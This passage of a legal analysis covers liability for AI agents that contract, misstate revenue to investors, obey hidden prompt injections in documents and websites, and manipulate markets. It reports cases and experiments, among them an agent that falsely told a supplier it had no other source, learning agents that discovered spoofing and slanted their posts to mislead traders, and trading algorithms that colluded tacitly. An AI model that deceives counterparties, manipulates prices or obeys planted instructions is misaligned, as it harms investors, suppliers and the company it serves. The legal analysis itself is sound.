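Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 should have known it. The court rejected this by four to one. The customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the majority considered the knowledge of Boonen, who had programmed B2C2's software. It asked whether he knew, or should have known,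 that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions.

This test fits a learning agent badly. The majority could ask why Boonen had chosen 10 bitcoin, but nobody chose the startup's $9.0 million figure in that way. The developer trained the model, the vendor may have written the agent's instructions, and the startup gave it a goal and some documents. Any of them might count as the programmer, and possibly none of them foresaw the answer. If the model were set to give the same answer every time, it would be deterministic in one sense, but still no person would have decided on that answer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

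The majority also counted what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was formed, and this part of the test does carry over. A founder who saw in the log that a supplier's program was quoting an absurd price by mistake, and let the AI agent keep buying, would have the necessary knowledge under this rule.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was easy, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority called a similar test artificial, since the parties had chosen to trade without a human check. That objection is reasonable on a fast exchange, where others may soon buy whatever the programs have traded. Mance's test seems better for an ordinary supply contract that a person can cancel the next morning,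 and it works regardless of how the software reached its decision.

### When both sides use AI agents

In one of the vending simulations, an agent won a 40 percent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. If a real supplier's sales manager granted such a discount, the supplier could seek to rescind the contract because it relied on a material falsehood. If the supplier's own AI agent granted it, the buyer could object that no person at the supplier had read or believed the claim.

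This objection should fail. A company that uses software to respond to buyers' statements relies on them through that software, just as it agrees to contracts through it. The supplier may even have better evidence of reliance than a manager's memory, since an expert could rerun the agent without the false claim. English criminal law already partly addresses the problem, because under the Fraud Act 2006 a person can make a false representation to a machine. But PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) reported a law firm's view that disputes between companies' AI agents had not yet fully reached the courts.

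### Hidden instructions

A counterparty can also attack the other side's AI agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read so that it follows them instead of its owner's. For example, a supplier could use white text on a white background to hide instructions in a draft contract, so that the startup's agent accepts a higher price or confirms a delivery that never arrived.

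People have already tried similar tricks. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes how, in May 2026, a Brazilian labor court sanctioned two lawyers who had hidden white text in a petition. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records two campaigns in which instructions hidden in websites caused AI agents to make unauthorized payments.

A supplier that deliberately plants such an instruction should not be able to enforce the resulting contract. The startup could rescind for fraud, or argue under E-SIGN that the agent's acceptance was not attributable to it. If the supplier's own AI agent planted the text without anyone knowing, fraud would be hard to prove, but the startup could still argue that the supplier caused its mistake. The startup is also protected if a lender tricks the startup's agent into overstating revenue and then complains,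 because the lender did not believe the figure it had dictated.

The startup is in a worse position when a stranger planted the instruction and the counterparty is innocent. Suppose hidden text on a website causes the agent to send a lender the $9.0 million figure. The lender has still relied on a material false statement from the startup's agent, and any warranty covering the figure is false. The stranger is the real wrongdoer but may be impossible to find. Between the startup and the lender, the startup should bear the loss, because only it could have limited what its agent read.

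Bauer and Langenbucher support this allocation for listed companies. They call prompt injection foreseeable in any system that outsiders can reach, and treat a successful attack through a foreseeable route as a failure of the company's internal controls. They expect a company to restrict the sources its agent can read, filter what it retrieves and test it against attacks. These are recommendations for what regulators should require, so they don't establish that a company without these defenses is already negligent. But a private lender could use the same reasoning to argue that a startup was careless to let its agent read any website and then write to lenders without review.

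Stolen payments are harder to recover. If hidden text makes the agent send $50,000 to a fraudster, the startup can sue the fraudster. But the startup's bank will usually not have to refund the money if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The startup will still owe the supplier it meant to pay.

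## What if the agent manipulates a market price?

An AI agent can also harm investors without telling them anything, by trading in a way that distorts a market price they rely on. US law on manipulation depends on purpose even more than the law on false statements does, because manipulative trades can look exactly like honest ones. If an agent finds a manipulative strategy by itself, and nobody at the company wanted or noticed it, US law would probably not treat anyone as a manipulator. EU law could still hold the company responsible for the false signal its trades gave.

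### Lifting the price before an offering

The startup's private round had no market price to distort. Manipulation matters when a company sells something that already trades, such as listed shares or a crypto token, because new buyers usually pay close to the recent market price.

Suppose a small listed company plans to sell 5 million new shares at 10 percent below the previous week's average price. The shares trade at $4.00, so it expects to raise $18 million. It has told the AI agent that manages its spare cash to get the best result from the offering. In the week before the offering, while few other people are trading, the agent buys 200,000 of the company's existing shares, and the average price rises to $4.60. The offering now raises $20.7 million. If the agent paid $4.60 on average and the price then falls back to $4.00, the company loses $120,000 on the shares it bought but has taken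 an extra $2.7 million from the new investors.

The agent could also mislead the market with wash trades, in which the same owner is both buyer and seller, so others see activity although ownership hasn't changed. It could spoof the market by placing orders it plans to cancel, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. Or it could help its owner "pump and dump" an asset by promoting it with false or exaggerated claims before the owner sells. The law professor Tom Lin warns in Temple 10-Q's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026) that AI also makes it easy to fake recordings of executives that could move a share price. False promotion is a false statement, so the rules on who made it and what they knew apply, as they do to the startup's revenue figure. Trades and orders need separate rules because they contain no statement that a court can check against the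 books.

### When does a real purchase become manipulation?

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading in it, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. A neighboring provision prohibits wash trades if their purpose is to create a misleading appearance of activity. Investors can sue under section 9 only if the defendant took part willfully and the manipulation affected the price they paid or received. These provisions do not cover tokens that are not securities.

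Section 10(b) also bans "manipulative" devices. In *Hochfelder*, the Supreme Court read that word to mean intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by artificially affecting prices.

In the example, the agent bought real shares with the company's own money. Courts disagree about whether a bad purpose is enough to make such trades manipulative. In *Koch v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it can be enough. Donald Koch, an investment adviser, bought thinly traded bank shares for clients just before the market closed at the end of a month, which made the clients' accounts look more valuable. The SEC relied on messages and calls in which he discussed the closing prices he wanted. The court upheld the SEC's finding of manipulation and said the agency had to prove his intent but did not have to prove that he had moved the price.

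The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021). Credit Suisse had issued notes that lost value when the stock market became more volatile. In February 2018 volatility jumped, and the notes lost more than 90 percent of their value. Investors alleged that the bank had sold millions of extra notes, knowing that its own hedging trades during such a jump would help destroy the notes' value. The bank replied that it had only hedged its risk. The court held that ordinary market trades can be manipulative when the trader intends them to be, and let the claim proceed.

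In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, required more for manipulation than sales that can lower a price. A fund held notes that it could exchange for shares at a discount to the market price, so a lower price would give it more shares. It also sold the same companies' shares short, meaning it sold borrowed shares, which can push the price down. The court found no manipulation because the sales were real and the fund had not given the market false information or created a false impression of activity.

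Purchases by an agent that learned to buy before the offering might not count as manipulation under either approach. If the chief executive had told the agent to lift the price, the purchases would be unlawful under *Koch* even if the price had never moved. If the executive gave it only the general goal, no person had the forbidden purpose, even though the purchases are identical. Because *Koch* makes liability depend entirely on state of mind, it is the harshest approach for human traders but does the least about software. Under the Third Circuit's approach, investors would also have to explain what was false about a genuine purchase.

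The line "buying this week should raise the offering price" in the agent's log would closely resemble the purpose described in section 9(a)(2). As with the line in case D, a court would still have to attribute that purpose to someone. An executive who read the line and left the agent running through the next offering would face a much greater risk of liability.

One US rule partly closes this gap. Rule 102 of the SEC's Regulation M generally bars a company from buying its own shares, whatever its reason, in the one to five business days before it prices a public offering of them. The rule would cover some or all of the purchases in the example, but not purchases by an agent that lifted the price a few weeks earlier.

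### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and similar contracts, has expressly banned spoofing since 2010. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that, under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reckless trading is not enough to count as spoofing. The SEC has to pursue spoofing in shares under the general provisions on manipulation and fraud.

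The leading case is *United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which a program's design helped prove its owner's intent. In 2011 Michael Coscia hired a programmer to automate his futures trading. The software placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side, which moved the price toward the small one. It canceled the large orders within a fraction of a second, or as soon as either the small order or part of a large one traded. On one exchange, about 36 percent of his small orders traded, compared with only 0.08 percent of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy". The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction.

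The program in *Coscia* was good evidence because a person had specified what it should do. A learning agent may produce the same pattern without anyone specifying it. In a 2022 experiment, Byrd simulated a market with about 1,000 traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the list of open orders. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and confirmed that it could profit from the traders who watched that list. He then replaced it with a reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error from a reward equal to realized profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The agent learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

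Byrd had given the agent the moves it needed, including bids just below the market price and the option to cancel them, but not a plan for combining them. A prosecutor could present the same lopsided statistics as in *Coscia*, but no programmer could testify about a decoy. Byrd concluded that inadvertent spoofing by such an agent might not violate the law.

The company's position changes once it notices the pattern. If a compliance officer reports that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders as soon as its small ones trade, and the chief executive keeps it running because it makes money, a jury could infer that the executive intends those cancellations. Merely suspecting a problem would probably not be enough to show intent, given the CFTC's guidance on recklessness. Byrd also showed that a company can train an agent to avoid the pattern. When he reduced his agent's rewards for sequences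 of orders that resembled spoofing, it avoided them and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

(Prosecutors have struggled to convict a supplier. They charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose firm had built software for a futures trader who spoofed. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.)

### What happens when a language model trades or posts?

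*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a later experiment that tested manipulation through social media posts instead of orders. A trading agent chose its trades and how positive or negative to sound about a stock, and a small language model wrote posts in that tone. A second trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it saw. The first agent's only instruction was to maximize its reward.

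The first agent learned to slant its posts so that the second trader's orders helped it. Over 180 trials with nine securities, its average profit was 50 percent higher than when it could trade but not post, and the second trader lost about 14 percent more. Real gains would probably be smaller, because the second trader never learned to distrust the posts and Byrd measured the profits on the same trading periods the first agent had trained on.

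The law on false statements does not account for a lie and its purpose being split between two systems, as they were in this experiment. The language model wrote the false claims but had no stake in the trades, while the trading agent benefited from the claims but, as Byrd notes, did not know what its actions meant. Together they ran something close to a pump and dump, although neither had a plan to deceive that a court would recognize.

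*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found much less to worry about. It gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 honest tasks in a simulated market. In each 12-minute session, a model either bought a set quantity cheaply or acted as a market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell. Software checked the orders for three patterns that resemble spoofing and for trades in which the model was both buyer and seller.

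Every alert in the 1,680 sessions was for a model trading with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it acted as a market maker with no automatic check on its orders, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions also included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. In a separate test, the researchers asked Sonnet 240 times to design a spoofing strategy, and it refused every time.

These self-trades look like wash trades in the market's records, but they seem to have happened because the model did not account for its own open orders. They are not manipulation under section 9 without a purpose of misleading others. The Claude models may have behaved differently from Byrd's 2022 spoofing agent because that agent learned by practicing in the market for profit, while the Claude models were already trained and received only instructions. A company that trained a language model further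 on its trading profits could see different results.

### Can trading agents collude without communicating?

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the best-known study of manipulation without intent, concerns collusion. It simulated a market with two trading algorithms that knew what an asset was worth. In each period they chose how much to buy or sell, and a market maker set the price from the total of all orders, including random ones from other traders. If both algorithms traded heavily, the price moved close to the true value and left them little profit. In a perfect cartel, each would trade about a quarter less than under competition.

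Each algorithm sought only its own profit. It could see the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, but not the other algorithm's orders, and the two could not communicate. They learned by trial and error until their strategies had not changed for a million periods. The researchers ran 1,000 such sessions and measured collusion as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the algorithms' average profit, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit of a perfect cartel. Competition gives 0 and a cartel gives 1.

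When there was little random trading and many other investors traded without following news about the asset's value, Δ averaged about 0.75. The algorithms earned roughly 10 percent more than they would have under competition. The researchers then forced one algorithm to trade more for a single period. In the next period, both traded aggressively and lost money, which is how members of a cartel punish a cheat. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' memory, so they could no longer detect cheating, Δ fell to zero.

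When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms still made extra profits but did not punish each other. A large order sometimes coincided by chance with random orders in the same direction and lost a lot of money. The algorithm then avoided large orders and never learned that they were usually worthwhile. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both settings, more collusion made prices less accurate and trading more costly, so a company pricing its offering from such a market would have a worse guide to what its shares were worth.

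US law barely addresses either version. Section 9(a)(2) concerns trades meant to induce others to trade, whereas these algorithms profited by trading less aggressively. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" for this reason and asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. Brown is mostly right about current law. But Dou told Fortune (2025) that securities regulators also aim to keep markets competitive and efficient, and the algorithms damaged both, whether or not "collusion" is the right word.

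Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested how much of this behavior depends on punishment. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate, and compared what its rival did in the two versions. In their trading market, the same kind of Q-learning algorithms that Dou and colleagues used moved 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel. But when one agent deviated, its rival did not react at all, and the deviation was profitable. Dou and colleagues had predicted that punishment would not develop without the investors who trade without following the news, and Tran and Yu's market had no such investors, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

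Results varied among language models. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. GPT-5.4-nano held back even more than a cartel would, but its rival did not respond to a deviation, so GPT-5.4-nano was apparently following a poor rule of thumb. In a separate pricing game, most agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one. An investigator who read only their logs could therefore infer a threat that did not appear in the agents' behavior.

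*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the AI sellers Agrawal and colleagues studied in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) colluded more when they could message each other. Messages would also give a prosecutor something resembling an agreement, although a court would have to decide whether two companies can agree through software when nobody at either company knew. Collusion without messages is harder to detect, since each company's log may show only cautious trading. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own software to look for such patterns across firms.

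### The false signal under EU law

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that are likely to secure an artificial price. The text does not require intent. It specifically mentions orders from algorithms, including canceled ones. A trader can avoid the prohibition by showing both that the trade had a legitimate reason and that it followed a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted very few such practices.

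The listed company in the example would have a serious problem under this article, however little its chief executive knew. Its agent's purchases raised the price that new investors paid, and their profitability is not a legitimate reason for making them. The article would also cover spoofing by a learning agent, because the false impression of demand is the same whether or not anyone planned it. Even accidental self-trades could violate it if they were frequent enough to mislead others about how actively a share was trading.

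The regulation is more lenient about statements than about orders. Someone who spreads false information violates it only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. If an agent posted a false claim about the company's sales, the company could argue, as the founder in case C would, that it had tested the agent carefully and had no warning. The distinction makes some sense because people often repeat false reports innocently but normally control their own orders. A company that uses an AI agent, though, controls both the agent's orders and its posts.

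The regulation covers instruments that trade on EU markets, so it would not apply to the startup's private shares. The EU's rules on crypto-assets contain a similar test for tokens, and the UK kept the regulation's approach after leaving the EU. A violation can lead to fines without proof of intent, but EU law requires member states to criminalize manipulation only when it is serious and intentional. Whether investors can recover their losses depends mostly on national law.

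### Would a rule based on effects catch honest traders?

Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation doctrine assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that AI agents threaten this assumption especially directly. Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor at Duke, had already argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that algorithms cannot form intent in the legal sense and that the intent of the people behind them is often nearly impossible to prove. She proposed basing liability on the harm that an algorithm's trading does to the market.

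The main reply is that honest trading has many of the same effects. Any large purchase can raise a price. Market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change, and a company may buy back its shares because it thinks they are cheap. If traders were liable for the effect alone, they might place fewer orders, making trading more expensive for everyone else. Even mechanical limits can reduce trading. In the experiment by Nandi and colleagues, automatic checks stopped every self-trade but also cut Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 percent, mostly because they limited how many price levels it could quote.

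In 1991, the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross went further, arguing that no objective test can separate manipulative trades from honest ones. They thought the law should stop trying, partly because manipulation with real trades is rarely profitable, since buying pushes the price up but selling pushes it back down. That argument is good for someone who only trades, but much weaker when a company is raising money, because the company doesn't need to sell its 200,000 shares at a profit. It gains $2.7 million from the offering and can afford to lose $120,000 on the trades.

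This suggests limiting rules that don't require proof of intent to situations where a trader gains from the price itself, as Regulation M does for companies about to sell shares. A ban on buying before an offering is easy to program into an agent and prevents little honest trading. Such a rule would not cover the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues found. That collusion would also be the hardest case for a broader rule to cover, because a regulator would have to punish a trader for buying too little.

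## What supervision does the law expect of the deploying company?

US law has no general rule that a company must supervise its AI agent, so the supervision it expects depends on the kind of company. A brokerage firm must have a written system of supervision, and a listed company must have procedures for checking what it discloses. A private startup has neither duty, but how much care it took can decide several of the claims its investors could bring.

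### A private startup

The startup in the example could legally let its AI agent write to investors without supervision. If the agent then misled them, the lack of supervision would make negligence easy to prove, and the startup would probably lose the reasonable-care defense under state securities acts. Ignoring specific warnings could also amount to recklessness.

Supervision can also protect the founder personally. Under Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who controls a violator is also liable, unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. For example, if the startup were liable under Rule 10b-5 because a sales manager had knowingly given its agent a false figure, an innocent founder who controlled the startup would rely on the good-faith defense.

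How much supervision good faith requires depends on the defendant and the court. In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), the Ninth Circuit expected a brokerage firm to show that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. Courts may ask less of a startup's founder, who has no separate duty to supervise. The Second Circuit also requires investors to show that the controlling person took a culpable part in the fraud, which makes the claim much harder to bring in New York.

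Section 20(a) does not help the funds in case C, because it depends on someone else's violation and nobody violated Rule 10b-5. The funds also could not name the AI agent as the violator, because the Act's definition of a "person" covers people, companies and governments, but not software.

### A listed company

A listed company must maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting the right information to management in time for the company's SEC reports. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the legal requirements can face up to ten years in prison.

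These rules focus on formal reports, but the SEC's 2018 case against Tesla suggests that they can also cover an AI agent's chat with an investor. Tesla had told investors that it might announce important news through Elon Musk's Twitter account. According to the SEC, it had no procedure for deciding whether his tweets contained information that belonged in its reports, and no adequate process for checking their accuracy. Tesla paid $20 million without admitting or denying the charge, which did not require proof of intent. A listed company that presents an AI agent as a source of financial information and does not check what it writes would be in a similar position. But a settlement does not bind courts, and the SEC might later read the rule more narrowly.

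Regulation FD, which stands for "fair disclosure", deals with a different risk. When a listed company gives important unpublished information to analysts, professional investors or shareholders likely to trade on it, it must also give that information to the public. An intentional disclosure requires a simultaneous announcement. For an unintentional one, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official learns of it, or until the next trading day opens, whichever is later. (Disclosure to someone who has agreed to keep the information confidential is exempt.)

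Regulation FD is hard to apply to an AI agent because it treats a disclosure as intentional only if the person who makes it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both important and unpublished. A leak by an agent would therefore usually count as unintentional, and the deadline for public disclosure might never start if no senior official reads the agent's log. The company could still face liability for weak controls, but Regulation FD gives it little reason to check the log.

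Selective disclosure can also happen gradually. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's claim that AT&T staff had privately called analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their revenue forecasts. An agent that answers analysts' questions separately could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, which does not apply to the startup because it files no public reports.

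In their policy letter for a German research institute, Bauer and Langenbucher argue that existing law on disclosure and market abuse is adequate in substance, but that regulators should say more clearly what it requires of AI agents. They would treat anything an agent says through a channel the company controls as the company's own communication. They would also require five things of the company:

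- oversight of the agent as part of the company's governance
- separation of public from confidential data
- safeguards against manipulation
- records of the agent's output that an auditor can check
- human oversight of messages that could move the market

Separating the data is probably the most effective of the five requirements against leaks, because an agent can't reveal figures it has no access to. It works less well for a private startup, whose investors expect to see unpublished accounts, so the startup would need to control which investors receive which documents. Separation also doesn't prevent false statements, since an agent limited to published figures can still misstate annual results by multiplying the best month by 12. The requirements are proposals to regulators, though a court might use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

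### Brokers and advisers

The strictest duties fall on brokerage firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC, sets rules that its member brokerages must follow. If the startup had hired one of these firms to find investors, and the firm had used an AI agent, two of those rules would matter most.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise the people who work for it, through written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that they follow the law. Those people include the staff who run an AI agent, but not the agent itself. The rule also requires the firm to review its correspondence. FINRA says its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations*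 (2025) adds that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written procedures to the technology they use.

Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced and bans false or misleading claims, even unintentional ones. How much review a message needs depends on who receives it. A message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must usually approve before the firm sends it. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may review afterward, often by sampling. The firm can set its own review procedures for messages sent only to institutions, including any venture fund with at least $50 million in assets.

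AI agents make it harder to tell retail communications from correspondence. An agent might write 500 investors slightly different answers to the same question. The firm could call these 500 separate letters, while FINRA could call them one retail communication with small variations. Plyler (2025) writes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output can fall into any of the three categories, depending on its audience and distribution, and that firms must review and keep it under the rules for that category. If the agent took the $9.0 million figure from one shared template, FINRA would have the better argument.

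Investment advisers registered with the SEC must adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. An adviser can violate this rule by having inadequate policies, even if nobody was misled. Managers who advise only venture capital funds are usually exempt from registration and so from the rule.

In August, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that financial firms were using AI more than ever but that few had adopted clear policies on human oversight.

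### When must the vendor register as a broker?

A vendor could bring these duties on itself through how it charges. The Exchange Act defines a broker as anyone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and brokers must normally register with the SEC and join FINRA. Courts consider several facts together, including whether the business looks for investors, joins negotiations, comments on the merits of the investment and receives a fee that depends on a sale. They treat this kind of fee as an important sign of a broker because it rewards high-pressure selling, though at least one federal court has refused to treat it as decisive by itself.

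Suppose the vendor charges the startup 3 percent of the money raised instead of $3,000 a month. On a $20 million round, the vendor would earn $600,000, compared with $36,000 for a year's subscription. If it also chooses which funds the agent contacts and adjusts the pitch to raise more, it looks much like a broker using software. If the startup chooses the funds and runs the agent itself, the vendor can more plausibly say it only supplied a tool, although the success fee would weaken that argument.

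In 1991, the singer Paul Anka planned to give a hockey team the names of potential investors in exchange for 10 percent of whatever they invested. SEC staff did not object to his doing this without registering, but he had promised not to contact the investors about the deal. An AI agent that writes to investors and answers their questions does far more than supply names.

Registration matters in case C because the SEC can show that someone acted as an unregistered broker without proving intent. The startup might also be able to cancel the vendor's fee under section 29(b) of the Exchange Act, which limits the rights of a party whose contract violates the Act. But neither claim depends on whether the agent told the truth, so an honest vendor could lose its fee while a dishonest one that charged a flat subscription kept it.

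The SEC has not said when the supplier of a fundraising agent must register. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, its chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that the agency consider how the definition of a broker applies to software, but he was discussing markets that run on blockchains.

### What must directors do?

The startup's directors owe duties to the company, usually under Delaware law because most US startups are incorporated there. *In re Caremark* (1996) established that Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for reporting and controlling its legal risks. The judge called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that such claims are hard to win. *AI Accountability from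 the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) explains that directors are liable only if they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what an utter failure can look like. Three people died in a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries. Its managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

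Petrin thinks this reasoning could support claims over AI that is central to a company's business or especially risky. On this view, Polsia and Lyzr, which sell AI agents, seem more exposed to such claims than a company that uses an agent only to answer investors. But a board that let an agent run a $20 million financing without asking how anyone checked its answers would struggle to describe its system of control.

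Directors are not liable just because a system works badly. If the board had asked for monthly test results but missed the problem in them, it would have been careless at worst. Company charters usually protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but cannot do so for bad faith.

Directors face a greater risk of liability if they ignore a warning. Petrin quotes a Delaware decision that directors cannot ignore red flags "waved in one's face", and argues that harms already in litigation should put managers on notice. The second point seems weaker for false statements to investors. News that other companies' agents had misled customers would give the startup's board reason to be careful, but would not show that its own agent was inflating revenue. If the directors read an engineer's email saying that it was, and let the agent continue until the round closed, shareholders could argue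 that they had knowingly let the company mislead investors, which is bad faith.

Officers have similar duties within their own areas. In *McDonald's* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against the company's former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem, even if imperfectly. The founder in case B is an officer who received warnings and did nothing, which is closer to what the head of human resources was accused of. The founder could probably have avoided liability by ordering a real investigation of the agent, even if it had missed the cause.

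The liability of a director who never read the warning is less clear. Delaware requires a conscious failure, so an honest director who overlooked one line in a long board paper would probably escape liability. Petrin describes a stricter attitude in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), in which the Federal Court of Australia said that directors cannot use the volume of their papers as an excuse. The court accepted that AI might help directors read their papers, but warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading. Its comments on AI were not necessary to the decision and do not bind US courts.

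Even a successful *Caremark* claim would do little for the funds. Shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Delaware also generally requires plaintiffs to have owned shares when the wrong occurred, and the funds did not yet own any when the agent misled them. The claim is more useful to earlier shareholders, whose company may have to pay for the false figure.

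Petrin argues more broadly that liability to outsiders should shape what boards do internally. This seems right for the startup. The risk that investors will get their money back from the company gives its directors much more reason to supervise the agent than the risk that a shareholder will win a *Caremark* suit.

### What regulators have said, and what binds

Most recent US statements on AI agents create no new duties. (They can also be hard to find. Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal agencies have called AI "super intelligence", as Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains.)

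Atkins said in 2026 that firms must answer for "the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and tell investors how they use those tools. He also promised that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. In another speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (March 2026), he said that misconduct remains misconduct "regardless of the medium" and opposed disclosure checklists for each new technology. He said in both speeches that the views were his own, so neither binds the SEC or a court. His statement about responsibility is compatible with every result in case C. A firm can be responsible for its agent's false figure under a state securities act without being guilty of fraud.

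The SEC's priorities for examining brokers and advisers have more practical effect. They list what examiners will look for over the next year, and Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026) reports that the list includes threats from superintelligence. A firm must let the examiners in and show them its records. But the priorities do not change the rules examiners apply, and examiners will not visit a private startup that is neither a broker nor an adviser.

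FINRA has been more specific about AI agents. Its annual oversight report first discussed them in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The next edition appeared on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can go beyond their intended scope and build on invented facts, and that firms may struggle to audit what the agents did. It suggested that firms give agents narrow access, keep them out of trading and payment systems, log their activity in detail and decide who can shut them down.

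These suggestions are not rules, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to argue that its supervision under Rule 3110 was reasonable. They are also less suited to agents that mainly communicate than to agents that take other actions. A fundraising agent, for example, can do harm with only an email account and no access to payments.

Members of Congress have pressed the SEC to say more. On June 23, 2026, seven members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to Atkins about brokerage platforms that let customers' AI agents trade for them. The platforms disclosed that they did not supervise or audit these agents. The members asked 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own duties, what liability developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker. They requested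 answers by July 31, but the letter could not compel the SEC to reply, and it is unclear whether it did. Although the letter is about trading, clear answers on registration would also help vendors of fundraising agents.

On November 9, the SEC held a public roundtable on super intelligence and "machine-understandable data", meaning data that software can read reliably. A roundtable cannot create a duty to supervise AI agents. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) says that the SEC wanted feedback and describes plans for two panels, one on how the market uses the technology and one on its risks and costs. SEC chair Atkins warned that the technology depends on the integrity of its inputs, according to *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026). That is good advice for the startup, but its agent could still produce the false $9.0 million from accurate accounts.

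The UK makes individuals more directly accountable, at least in financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) says the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The guidance rests on existing law. If a firm breaks the FCA's rules, the regulator can penalize the senior manager responsible for that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike a shareholder in Delaware, the regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith. An ordinary startup raising money for itself is normally outside this system.

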